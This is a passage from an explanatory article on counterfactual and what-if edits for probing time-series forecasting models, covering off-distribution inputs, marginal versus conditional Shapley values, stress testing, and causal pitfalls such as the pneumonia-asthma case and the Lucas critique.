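The retrieved windows, which are real histories, are a tougher comparison. In this test they put 91% of forecast steps in range and were slightly closer to the original than ConTex's edits. ConTex clearly beat them on both validity measures in only eight of the 16 combinations, and its average validity was 0.910, against 0.891 for retrieval. Easy targets gave retrieval some help, since nearly half the windows in one dataset already met the easiest target. Retrieval also changes almost every step of the history, so it doesn't show which part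 mattered.

Users can trade one measure for another. When Voets and colleagues put more weight on small changes and less on a concentrated mask, the average distance fell from 16.0 to 11.8, but validity fell from 0.971 to 0.664. Switching to squared changes cut the distance to 5.9, but validity was 0.603 and only 7% of steps stayed unchanged. None of these settings tests whether the edited series looks real, and Voets and colleagues acknowledge that ConTex has no explicit plausibility constraint.

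### Searching over covariates

ForecastCF and ConTex change past values of the target series, which nobody can do in practice. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) changes only covariates, and only over the most recent steps. The user can exclude covariates that nobody controls, such as the weather. For a linear model and squared changes, Kinjo derives an exact formula for the best edit, which can be used to check the gradient search.

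Kinjo's experiments edit past covariates, where the size of an edit can be measured from the recorded value. Future covariates have no recorded value, so Kinjo suggests measuring from the latest value, a recent average or a separate forecast. This choice affects which edits count as small.

In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2026) train models to predict several quantiles of each covariate's next value. The value should fall below the 0.9 quantile, for example, 90% of the time. The search builds a scenario by picking a quantile for every covariate at every future step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, looks for scenarios that bring the forecast near the target, resemble current conditions and are likely given the past.

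Zuin and Veloso developed this method for a vacuum system at a Brazilian food company, with 33 variables recorded every three seconds. Their chosen model explained about half the variance in pressure 30 seconds ahead, so a scenario that brings the forecast pressure to the desired level could still leave the real pressure far from it.

### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) shows that adversarial and counterfactual examples both come from the same optimization problem, which is to find an input close to the original that produces a chosen output. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls the two formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations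 Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide.

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that very small input changes could steer six pre-trained forecasting models toward chosen patterns, such as a reversed trend.

With a long history window, many small input changes can add up to a large change in the forecast. For example, suppose a model reads 168 hourly demand values and has a sensitivity of +0.05 to every odd hour and −0.05 to every even hour. Raising the value at one odd hour by 1 moves the forecast by 0.05, but raising all the odd hours by 1 and lowering all the even hours by 1 moves it by 168 × 0.05 = 8.4. If the series runs at about 100, each value has changed by only 1%, but the edited series zigzags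 every hour, which real demand would not do.

Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactual and adversarial examples are the same. An adversarial example must make the model predict wrongly, whereas the prediction for a counterfactual example may be correct, so a model that was always right would have counterfactual examples but no adversarial ones.

That distinction is hard to apply to forecasts, because usually nobody knows what outcome would have followed an edited history. Freiesleben notes that an unrealistic input may have no correct answer at all. The hourly zigzag is probably such an input, so although it changes the forecast, we can't label the new forecast right or wrong.

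### Constraints on the edit

A common remedy is *sparsity*, which limits how many steps an edit changes. In the 168-hour example, an edit to a single hour would have to change its value by 168 to move the forecast by 8.4, replacing the zigzag with a huge spike. Sparse edits are easier to read but not necessarily more realistic.

Requiring *smoothness* rules out both the zigzag and the spike. Kinjo measures it by how abruptly an edited covariate changes direction from step to step, and Kreuzer and colleagues smooth their edits for the same reason. But raising all 168 hours together wouldn't change this model's forecast, because the positive and negative sensitivities cancel. A smooth search could miss the model's strange response to hourly noise, which may be a fault worth finding. It would also exclude real jumps, such as those caused by a power cut.

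Limiting the search to certain variables makes the resulting change easier to act on, but the change may have to be larger. If the search can't alter the covariate in the small forecaster, the last value has to rise by 7.5 to bring the forecast to 106. The search may also hold fixed variables that would change in reality.

Other methods keep the whole edited series close to real ones. Retrieving a recorded window guarantees a real history, but the data may contain no window that is close to the original input and also gives the chosen forecast. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) builds counterfactual examples for classifiers using a generative model trained to produce realistic series. The user then has to rely on a second model to determine what is realistic. Zuin and Veloso's quantile models have the same weakness. All these methods also keep the search away from unusual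 inputs, where some of the forecasting model's faults may lie.

Two other approaches are poorly suited to finding a model's faults. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) looks for an input change that works on several of the most accurate models at once. This filters out the quirks of any single model, but those quirks may be what a developer wants to find. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains a classifier so that its counterfactual examples are plausible, which may produce a better model but doesn't diagnose the old one.

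Even realistic edits can contradict each other. A forecasting model's input windows overlap, and Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that separate searches can give the same past hour different values. A shared network such as ConTex doesn't rule this out, because it receives a different window each time.

### What reaching the target shows about the model

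A successful search establishes that the model gives the chosen forecast for a particular edited input. With a penalty on the edit's size, it also gives a rough map of the model's sensitivities. In one of Kinjo's simulations the true formula was

next value = 0.6 × last value + 0.2 × A + 0.5 × B + noise

To produce a higher forecast, the search raised the latest A by 0.72 and the latest B by 1.72 on average. The edit to B was 2.4 times the edit to A, close to the ratio of 2.5 in the formula. One time step earlier, both edits were about 0.58 times as large, close to the carry-over of 0.6.

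The edits matched the true formula because the model had learned it well. If the model had swapped the coefficients of A and B, the search would have made the larger edit to A and could have reached the target just as easily. In a second simulation, the series depended mainly on the squares of the covariates, so either raising or lowering B could increase it. The average edit to B was close to zero even though B had a large effect on the series.

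Validity doesn't measure accuracy either. A forecaster that repeats the last of 168 hourly values for the next 24 hours can have almost perfect validity and compactness, even though its flat forecast misses any daily cycle in the data. To move its forecast from 100 into the range 106 to 110, the search only has to change the last value to 106, which puts all 24 steps in range and leaves the other 167 inputs unchanged.

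In the ForecastCF results, too, the most accurate network did not always have the highest validity. On a set of banking data, WaveNet was the most accurate of the four networks, with an average percentage error of 9.1% against 11.0% to 11.5% for the others. Its validity was 0.742, lower than the 0.781 and 0.792 of two less accurate networks. On share prices, WaveNet had the highest validity, 0.933, but N-Beats made more accurate forecasts.

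The accuracy figures compare forecasts with known outcomes, whereas validity compares them only with the range the user chose. A user can set the target to the outcome that followed the original input to search for an edit that would have removed a known forecast error.

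## Theory: edited inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

An edited input can be off-distribution even if each of its values is ordinary, and the more closely the values normally move together, the less likely a mismatch is. For example, two temperature sensors a few miles apart might have readings with a correlation of 0.95. If both are standardized so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, a reading of 1 or −1 is ordinary, since about a third of normally distributed readings lie farther from the average. But the two readings are nearly always close to each other, so a 1 from one sensor and a −1 from the other at the same time would be extremely rare.

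The squared Mahalanobis distance puts a number on this. It measures how far a pair of readings, a and b, lies from the center of the data, allowing for the correlation:

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.95 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.95²)

If both sensors read 1, the squared distance is 0.1/0.0975, or about 1.03. If one reads 1 and the other −1, it is 3.9/0.0975 = 40. For jointly normal readings, 99% of pairs have a squared distance below 9.2, and a squared distance of 40 or more occurs in about two pairs per billion. A tool that checks each value only against its own range would accept both pairs.

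Neighboring values in a time series are correlated in much the same way. Suppose each hour's standardized demand has a correlation of 0.95 with the hour before and depends on earlier hours only through that one. Three readings of 1 in a row have a squared distance of 1.05. Changing the middle reading to −1 raises the squared distance to 79, far above the 99% limit of 11.3 for three readings. Replacing it with the long-run average of 0, a common way to "remove" a value, still gives 20.5. With both neighbors at 1, the middle reading would normally lie between about 0.55 and 1.44.

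### Why training does not settle the answer

A good fit to past data says little about how a model handles inputs unlike any in those data. Take the small forecaster again, 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate, and suppose the covariate was 5 in every training record. Then this rule fits exactly as well:

next value = 5 + 0.8 × last value + 3 × covariate

With the covariate at 5, the last term and the constant add up to 20 in both rules. The rules therefore make the same forecast for every observed input, and no test on the observed data can tell them apart. Changing the covariate to 8 raises the forecast by 6 under the original rule and by 9 under its rival. Other rules that fit the data equally well could give any change in the forecast, including a fall.

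The result of the probe then depends on details of the training method. Gradient descent that starts with every coefficient at zero would give a constant of about 0.77 and a covariate coefficient of about 3.85, so the forecast would change by +11.5. A method that penalizes large coefficients but not the constant would set the covariate's coefficient to 0, and the forecast wouldn't change. This problem is called underspecification and is the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

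A covariate that always moved together with another input causes the same problem as one that never moved. Suppose the covariate always equaled a tenth of the last value, minus 5, as in the earlier pairings of 100 with 5 and 130 with 8. Then covariate + 5 − (last value / 10) was zero in every training record, and we can add any multiple of it to a forecasting rule without changing any training forecast. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that, for models in general, each such constraint on the data allows a family of functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

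The five models in the table agree on the two combinations found in training. The edit raises the covariate to 8 and leaves the last value at 100.

| Model | Forecast at 100 and 5 | Forecast at 130 and 8 | Forecast at 100 and 8 | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate | 100 | 130 | 106 | +6 |
| 15 + 0.7 × last value + 3 × covariate | 100 | 130 | 109 | +9 |
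| Repeat the last value | 100 | 130 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 + 10 × covariate | 100 | 130 | 130 | +30 |
| Random forest | 100 | 130 | 115 | +15 |

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training records into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group that an input falls into. Suppose the records form two clusters, around the two combinations in the table. A tree that splits on the last value puts the edited input in the lower cluster and forecasts 100, while a tree that splits on the covariate puts it in the upper cluster and forecasts 130. If half the trees split on each, the forest forecasts 115. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute the odd behavior of forests on edited inputs to this mechanism.

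Two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 sometimes move separately, which gives the model a little more to learn from. With enough data, a linear model's coefficients can be estimated precisely, though their standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as they would be without the correlation. The curve fitted by a neural network or a random forest can take many shapes, so a good fit near the data restricts its forecasts far from the data much less. In a simulation by Hooker and Mentch, strong correlation distorted importance scores for forests and neural networks but not for linear models.

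### The dispute over breaking correlations

Researchers have debated such edits mainly in connection with Shapley values, which are attribution scores from game theory. The calculation adds features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the average prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The model still needs values for the features not yet added, so the software fills them in from other records and reruns the model, in effect running a large batch of what-if probes.

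There are two ways to fill in the features not yet added. *Marginal* sampling ignores the features already added, which breaks the correlations between the two groups. *Conditional* sampling uses only values that would plausibly accompany the features already added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two methods agree only if the features are independent.

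Some methods shuffle one feature across records and measure the change in predictions or accuracy. Hooker and Mentch (joined by Zhou in a later version) object that this breaks correlations between features, so the results describe how the model extrapolates. If the features include sex and pregnancy, they note, shuffling tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

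Frye and colleagues call a model's behavior on such inputs "uncontrolled" and give an example where the right explanation is known. They generated records with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the other 15. A detector found every outlier, so its explanations should have given those five features the highest scores. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at low noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Marginal sampling had mixed values from different records, creating new disagreements that the detector also flagged as outliers. Conditional sampling did far better, but the conditions were near ideal because Frye and colleagues had defined the distribution and could sample from it directly.

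*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal sampling by distinguishing a property of the real object from the number entered into the model. Temperature and demand may be linked in the world, but a user can change the temperature entered into a demand model without changing the past demand entered. The model still produces an output, and comparing it with the original output shows how the temperature input affects the calculation. The only causal assumption needed is that the inputs determine the output.

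The table of five models supports both positions. Breaking the link between the last value and the covariate is the only way to tell the models apart by their forecasts, and it correctly shows that one model ignores the covariate and another uses only the covariate. But neither the forecast changes (0, +6, +9, +15 and +30) nor the training data show which model is right about an input of 100 and 8.

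Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. Conditional scores were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. A defender of marginal scores could reply that zero is correct because changing the sex input no longer affects the adjusted network's predictions, even though they can still be biased through inputs correlated with sex.

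In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attribution scores should depend on the purpose. Their example of when to be true to the model is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, and set the features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected because the test measures the model's own output, and conditional scores can be high for features that the model doesn't use.

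Their example of when to be true to the data is a researcher looking for genes that affect a drug response, who is interested in the biology more than the model. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

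Papers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional approach is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal approach as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional approach standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops a conditional method but says it would be wrong to present it as the only defensible choice, because the two approaches estimate different quantities. Explanations may be easier to use when the method breaks correlations between features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when they came from a variant that samples every missing feature independently, which makes unrealistic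 inputs even more common.

### The case from stress testing

The objection to unrealistic inputs is somewhat weaker if such inputs occur in use. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) gives two examples. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused record heating demand, frozen power plants and simultaneous sensor outages in Texas, and demand models that had done well in testing failed. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the errors of demand models grew to several times their usual size. The paper also describes failures in which each series looks normal by itself but the relation between the series breaks down, as with the two disagreeing sensors.

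An arbitrary edit may be a poor test of how a model would handle such events. Zhao and colleagues want testers to state the mechanism behind each test and to use quantities that an expert in the field would recognize, such as the length of an outage or the rate of sensor failure. By that standard, testing a covariate of 8 with a last value of 100 is worthwhile if someone can explain how the combination would arise.

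Stress tests that imitate faulty sensors have the further advantage that the reference response is zero. A broken thermometer doesn't change the weather, so any change in the forecast is an error in the response. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test 21 forecasters on corrupted histories, always scoring the forecasts against the original future. Standard forecasting benchmarks include no such faults, as *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) points out.

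One type of fault in TS-Fault changes when, how much or in which direction several series respond to a shared shock, so that each series looks plausible but the relation between them is wrong. This fault raised the errors of the 21 forecasting methods by only 0% to 3%. Improbable combinations therefore don't always produce wild forecasts, although some of the methods, such as repeating each series' last value, don't use the relations between series at all.

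Another fault, which combines missing data with a change in the trend and seasonal pattern, raised the error of the pre-trained forecaster TimesFM more than 800-fold. That figure needs more caution because the benchmark keeps the original future as the target. A model that continues the new pattern therefore counts as wrong, though it might be right after a real change of this kind.

The participants in this dispute are asking different questions, and each question calls for a different edit:

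| Question | Suitable edit |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model's calculation use? | Change one input and hold the others fixed, even if the combination is improbable |
| How does the model respond within the range of its training data? | Change an input only to values that occur alongside the others |
| What does knowing one input's value suggest about the forecast? | Set that input and redraw the others to match |
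| What will the model do in a fault or crisis? | Imitate a specific event that could occur |

Someone looking for errors often starts by asking which inputs the model uses. If editing an input unexpectedly leaves the forecast unchanged, that is informative even when the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. If the forecast does change, the size of the change is weaker evidence, because the training data may never have determined it.

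### Drawing edited values from their conditional distribution

The most direct way to avoid improbable combinations is to draw the new value from those that occur alongside the rest of the input. Hooker and Mentch list this among their alternatives to shuffling. If one of the two temperature sensors reads 1, the replacement for the other will usually lie between 0.34 and 1.56 and almost never be −1. If the model ignores the edited input, its forecast still won't change, because the other inputs stay the same.

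The drawback of this method is that the edits become small. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, a feature's importance score is proportional to the variance it has left once the other features are known. At a correlation of 0.95, about a tenth of the original variance is left, so the feature scores about a tenth as high as an uncorrelated feature with the same coefficient. In the example where the covariate always follows the last value, the covariate can only be 5 when the last value is 100, so no edit is possible.

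Conditional Shapley values use a different procedure, which sets one input and redraws the others to match it. If the user sets the covariate to 8, the software replaces the last value of 100 with 130, the value that accompanied 8 in training. All five models in the earlier table then forecast 130, a change of +30. This removes the dependence on extrapolation, since models that agree on the training data get the same result. But the model that repeats the last value also shows a change of +30, even though it ignores the covariate. Someone checking whether a demand forecaster uses temperature could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

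Janzing and colleagues prove the same point for Shapley values with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and simply returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both values are equally common, so the average prediction is ½. Consider a record where both are 1:

- If the calculation adds the second input first, the first input must also be 1, so the average prediction rises from ½ to 1. The second input gets a credit of ½.
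- If the calculation adds the first input first, the prediction is already 1, and the second input gets no credit.

The average over the two orders is ¼, for an input that the model never uses. With marginal sampling the score is 0.

Chen and colleagues found this effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, but conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with the features the model used. They think this could help detect bias, since a model may infer an excluded sensitive trait from correlated inputs. The score shows that the trait is connected to the predictions, but not which input to correct.

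Both procedures require a conditional distribution that is rarely known. A full Shapley calculation needs one for every subset of the inputs, and a history window of 20 values has more than a million subsets. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional approach, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. Conditional scores can also mislead if that dependence is poorly estimated.

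Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this with two features that range evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. A simple method predicts one feature from the other and adds a prediction error borrowed from another record. This can fail near the edge of the data, where a predicted value of 0.98 plus a borrowed error of 0.1 gives 1.08, which is outside the range. Their solution converts each feature's ranks to a normal distribution, swaps the errors on that scale and converts back, which keeps the results within the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that the converted features have a joint normal distribution. They built the example to meet this condition, but real series may not meet it, for instance if they are strongly linked only in a heat wave or a market crash.

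More flexible copulas link variables pair by pair. Gnasso derives an upper bound on the error from choosing the wrong kind of copula, but calculating it requires knowing how far the chosen copula is from the true one.

### Generative models and filled-in segments

A generative model can learn the conditional distribution from data without a fixed formula. Frye and colleagues train one to fill in missing features. They also offer a second method that directly learns the average prediction for each subset of features. The second method is more stable, but it produces no filled-in records for a user to inspect.

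Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that a generative model is slow and may produce inputs that look realistic but still fall outside the training distribution. The forecast also depends on what the generative model puts in the gap. If a forecast changes after the generative model replaces one day's values, the cause may be the loss of the original values or some feature of the new ones.

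Time series allow simpler ways of filling a gap. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, draws a straight line across a removed segment to avoid artificial spikes at its edges. In the earlier example of three readings of 1, interpolation would put the middle reading back at 1, almost exactly the value its neighbors imply. Interpolation works less well over a full day, because a straight line from one midnight to the next removes the daily cycle and leaves a flat day that may be unlike any in the data.

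*TIMING* (2025) criticizes another common choice, shrinking the whole series toward zero. Because all the values shrink together, the pattern over time survives, and the test can't show what happens when the pattern breaks. The paper's method changes only some segments, which disturbs relations over time while keeping the edited series closer to the original.

### Distance and density warnings

A tool can warn the user about improbable edits instead of restricting them. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates the probability density of the original series and checks whether edited series fall in low-density regions. The Mahalanobis distance can serve the same purpose, but both methods become less reliable for long windows. Hooker and Mentch note that density estimates are likely to be inaccurate when there are many features.

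A long window can also hide a bad edit. In the example of three hourly readings, changing the middle one from 1 to 0 raised the squared distance to 20.5, well above the limit of 11.3. In a week of 168 readings with the same correlation, the squared distance averages 168 and the 99% limit is about 214. The same edit adds about 19.5, which would raise the distance for an average week to only about 188, so the edit would pass the check. Comparing the edited reading with its neighbors would work better, since the reading lies more than four standard deviations from the value they imply.

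Qiu and colleagues argue against a fixed cut-off because it treats everything on the same side alike. They give each edited image an "inlier score" from 0 to 1 and multiply the model's predicted probability by it, so that improbable images count for less. A model's own confidence can't replace this score, since they cite an image classifier that was 91% confident about pure noise. The multiplication doesn't carry over directly to forecasting, because a score of 0.5 would turn a demand forecast of 106 into a meaningless 53. A forecasting tool could instead use the scores as weights when it averages forecast changes over many edits.

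*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise between marginal and conditional sampling. The method breaks the correlations between features, then keeps only the inputs that a second model classifies as belonging to the training distribution. This allows more varied edits than conditional sampling when features are loosely correlated, but it has the same problem when they are tightly correlated. If the covariate is 8, for example, the classifier should accept only last values near 130, so the model that repeats the last value again shows a change of about +30 for the covariate, which it does not use.

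A warning also doesn't mean the forecast is wrong, because the model may have learned a rule that holds well beyond its training data, as some weather models appear to have done. A low distance doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since models also make errors on familiar inputs.

### Disagreement between models

If the training data don't determine the response to an edit, separately trained models may respond differently, and the spread of their forecast changes can serve as a warning. Hooker and Mentch tested this with 100 small neural networks. The outcome depended on one feature, which had a correlation of 0.9 with a second, irrelevant feature. The networks' predictions differed much more away from the data than near them.

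Random forests trained on the same kind of data had a different problem, a shared bias that training more forests would not remove. Hooker and Mentch averaged 100 forests and found that predictions away from the data still depended on the irrelevant feature as well as the relevant one. The bias came from the way trees assign an unfamiliar input to a distant group of records.

With the small forecaster, this false agreement can be complete. If the covariate was always 5 in training and every model in the group has a penalty on large coefficients, they will all give the covariate a coefficient of 0. Editing it from 5 to 8 then changes none of their forecasts, whatever the reference response is. Mixing different kinds of model makes this less likely, but requires building and maintaining several forecasters. Repeating the training of a large pre-trained forecaster is seldom practical. Comparing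 it with other published forecasters is easier, but they may differ in accuracy and training data as well as in how they extrapolate.

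## Theory: a forecast change is not the effect of an action

Even if every edit stays within the training distribution and the model has learned the data well, a forecast change can mislead about the world, as with the ice-cream sales and drownings. The simplest case has a hidden cause, U, behind both of the quantities that appear in the records:

X = U

Y = 2 × U

U might be the outdoor temperature, X the reading on a thermometer and Y the megawatts a town's air conditioners use. The model receives only X. In every record Y is twice X, so a good model learns a slope of 2, and editing the reading from 20 to 21 raises its forecast from 40 to 42. Both readings are common, and 42 is the right forecast for a day when the thermometer shows 21. But if someone warms the thermometer by hand from 20 to 21, the town still uses 40 megawatts.

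The change in the forecast after the edit can therefore be compared with two different values. Y is 2 higher on days when X happens to be 1 higher, but Y doesn't change when someone raises X by 1. Training on past records rewards a model for matching the first case. Writers on causal inference mark the second with a "do", as in do(X = 21).

X may also have an effect of its own. If Y = b × X + c × U, a linear model that sees only X learns

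slope = b + c × (average rise in U per unit rise in X)

For the thermometer, b is 0 and the slope is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Now let X be a hotel's room price, U the demand for holidays and Y the number of bookings, all measured from their averages. Each unit of price reduces bookings by one, so b is −1, and each unit of demand adds two, so c is 2. The hotel raises its price by one unit for each unit of demand. The slope is then −1 + 2 × 1 = +1, so the forecast for bookings rises when the price does.

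This model's forecasts are all exact as long as the hotel keeps its pricing rule, although a developer who probes it may well conclude that it is broken. Forcing the slope to −1 would make the forecasts worse. When the price is 1 above average, bookings are also 1 above average, but the changed model would forecast 1 below, an error of −2. The original model is wrong only for a manager who wants to know how raising the price would affect bookings. A forecast change with an unexpected sign can thus be a correct prediction, which is also a problem for benchmarks that score whether forecasts move in the expected direction.

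### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a project from the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well.

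A what-if probe that adds asthma to a patient's record would lower the predicted risk, and this result correctly describes both the model and the data. Asthma may have caused the lower death rate by getting patients into intensive care. The danger was that the hospital would use the prediction to decide who received care. It might then send asthmatics home without the intensive care that had kept their risk low.

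The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC, the chance of ranking a patient who dies as higher risk than one who survives, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team rejected them anyway because, although it knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern, it couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. Probing the networks could have revealed such a pattern, but only if someone had thought to edit the relevant feature.

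Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to fit a model in which each feature adds a visible term to the risk. It also learned the asthma pattern, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor can delete or redraw such a term. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unedited model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

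### When people react to the policy

In economic time series, an action can also change the behavior that the model learned. This is the Lucas critique, set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes those expectations, so relations fitted under the old policy also change. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the time forecast well in the short run, but argued that this success was no evidence that they could compare policies.

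One of Lucas's examples concerns consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90% of their permanent income, the steady income they expect in the long run. They can't tell whether a change in income will last, so they estimate permanent income from a weighted average of current and past income. Say this year's income counts for 60%, last year's for 20%, the year before for 10%, and so on. Fitting a forecasting model to past spending recovers these weights. If the user raises this year's income by $100, forecast spending rises by 0.9 × $60 = $54.

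Now the government really does pay everyone $100. With these weights, Lucas's formulas give two different results:

| What people know about the payment | Actual rise in spending, first year | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|
| It comes once | $18 | $54 |
| It comes every year | $90 | $54 |

For the yearly payment, the forecast change rises to $72 in the second year and $81 in the third, but actual spending rises by the full $90 immediately. Incomes often vary by $100, so the extra $100 is an ordinary input. The forecast and actual changes differ because the model doesn't receive what people know about the payment.

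The errors can be large. Lucas examined estimates of a tax credit's effect on business investment that assumed firms expected the credit to be permanent. He calculated that the effect would be roughly 4.5 times as large if the credit were instead available for about one year in six, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted.

### A measure of how far a policy departs from the past

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, ask how large a policy change can be before this problem matters. They divide the change's effect into two parts. *Direct effects* are those the fitted model predicts while people's beliefs about policy stay the same. *Expectations-formation effects* come from changes in those beliefs, and the model does not capture them. If the expectations-formation effects are small, the model's what-if forecast is still usable.

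Leeper and Zha judge this by comparing the hypothetical policy with the ordinary surprises in past policy:

1. Fit a model that separates the central bank's usual response to the economy from random surprises in its interest rate.
2. Find the surprises that would produce the hypothetical path of the interest rate.
3. Calculate their combined effect on, say, output at the end of the forecast.
4. Divide that effect by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary surprises would have over the same period.

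They call a policy modest if the result is between -2 and 2 and not close to either limit. If the result is near or beyond either limit, people might conclude that the central bank had changed its rule.

For example, suppose a surprise of one standard deviation changes output by 1 in the same month, 0.8 in the next and 0.64 in the third. Ordinary surprises over three months then give third-month output a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8² + 0.64²) = 1.43. A persistent policy of three surprises of size 1 in a row changes third-month output by 2.44, so it scores 2.44/1.43 = 1.7. A single surprise of size 3 in the first month has the same total size but changes third-month output by only 1.92, so it has a lower score of 1.92/1.43 = 1.3.

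The contrast was much greater in a four-year simulation by Leeper and Zha. Small policy surprises in all 48 months scored 3.45 for output. The resulting change in beliefs had an effect of −3.50 on the same scale, which was enough to cancel the direct effect. When the central bank concentrated the same total in the first four months, the two figures were 0.22 and −0.17. People quickly revised their beliefs about the policy but returned to their earlier beliefs when it ended.

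Leeper and Zha also applied the measure to US policy in September 1990, when the main interest rate stood at 8.20%. Holding it there for four years scored −7.09 for output and 6.69 for unemployment. This required larger and larger surprises in the model, even though a constant rate looks unedited on a chart, because the central bank would normally have cut the rate as the economy changed. Raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months was a modest change, scoring −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Even so, the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 was 53% with this change, compared with 27% on the rate's actual path.

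A high score can be a false alarm. In a simulation where the old and new policies were fairly similar, the score for output was 3.32, but the expectations-formation effect was only −0.06. The measure can also miss a problem if people already doubt that the current policy will last. It depends on the first step, which requires assumptions about what the central bank could observe and how fast the economy reacts. A forecasting model that uses the interest rate as a covariate doesn't separate surprises from usual responses, so a common cause can distort even the estimate of the direct effect.

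### Risk predictions and past treatment

Medical records raise the same difficulty because they reflect how doctors treated patients. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) simulated a health measurement over 24 hours in hospital, with a treatment that raised it for two hours. At hour 12, the models predicted how much danger each patient would be in without further treatment.

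Schulam and Saria trained an ordinary model and a counterfactual model of the same form on patients treated under three policies, then tested both on one common set of patients. The ordinary model learned to predict what happened next, averaged over the treatments doctors went on to give. The counterfactual model's training accounted for each treatment separately, so it could predict how a patient would fare without further treatment. Only policies A and B met the counterfactual model's assumptions.

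| Measure | Model | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in risk score from policy A (scale 0 to 1) | Ordinary | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| | Counterfactual | 0 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| AUC | Ordinary | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

When the training data came from policy B instead of A, the ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by about eight points out of 100, while the counterfactual model's score hardly changed. Under policy C, both models' scores were unstable. Training only on untreated patients would not solve the problem, because doctors have reasons for leaving patients untreated, so those patients differ from the rest.

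Schulam and Saria then fitted a counterfactual model to real records of 428 intensive-care patients, many of whom received dialysis. They could check its forecasts only for the treatments the patients had received.

### When a forecast change does estimate an effect

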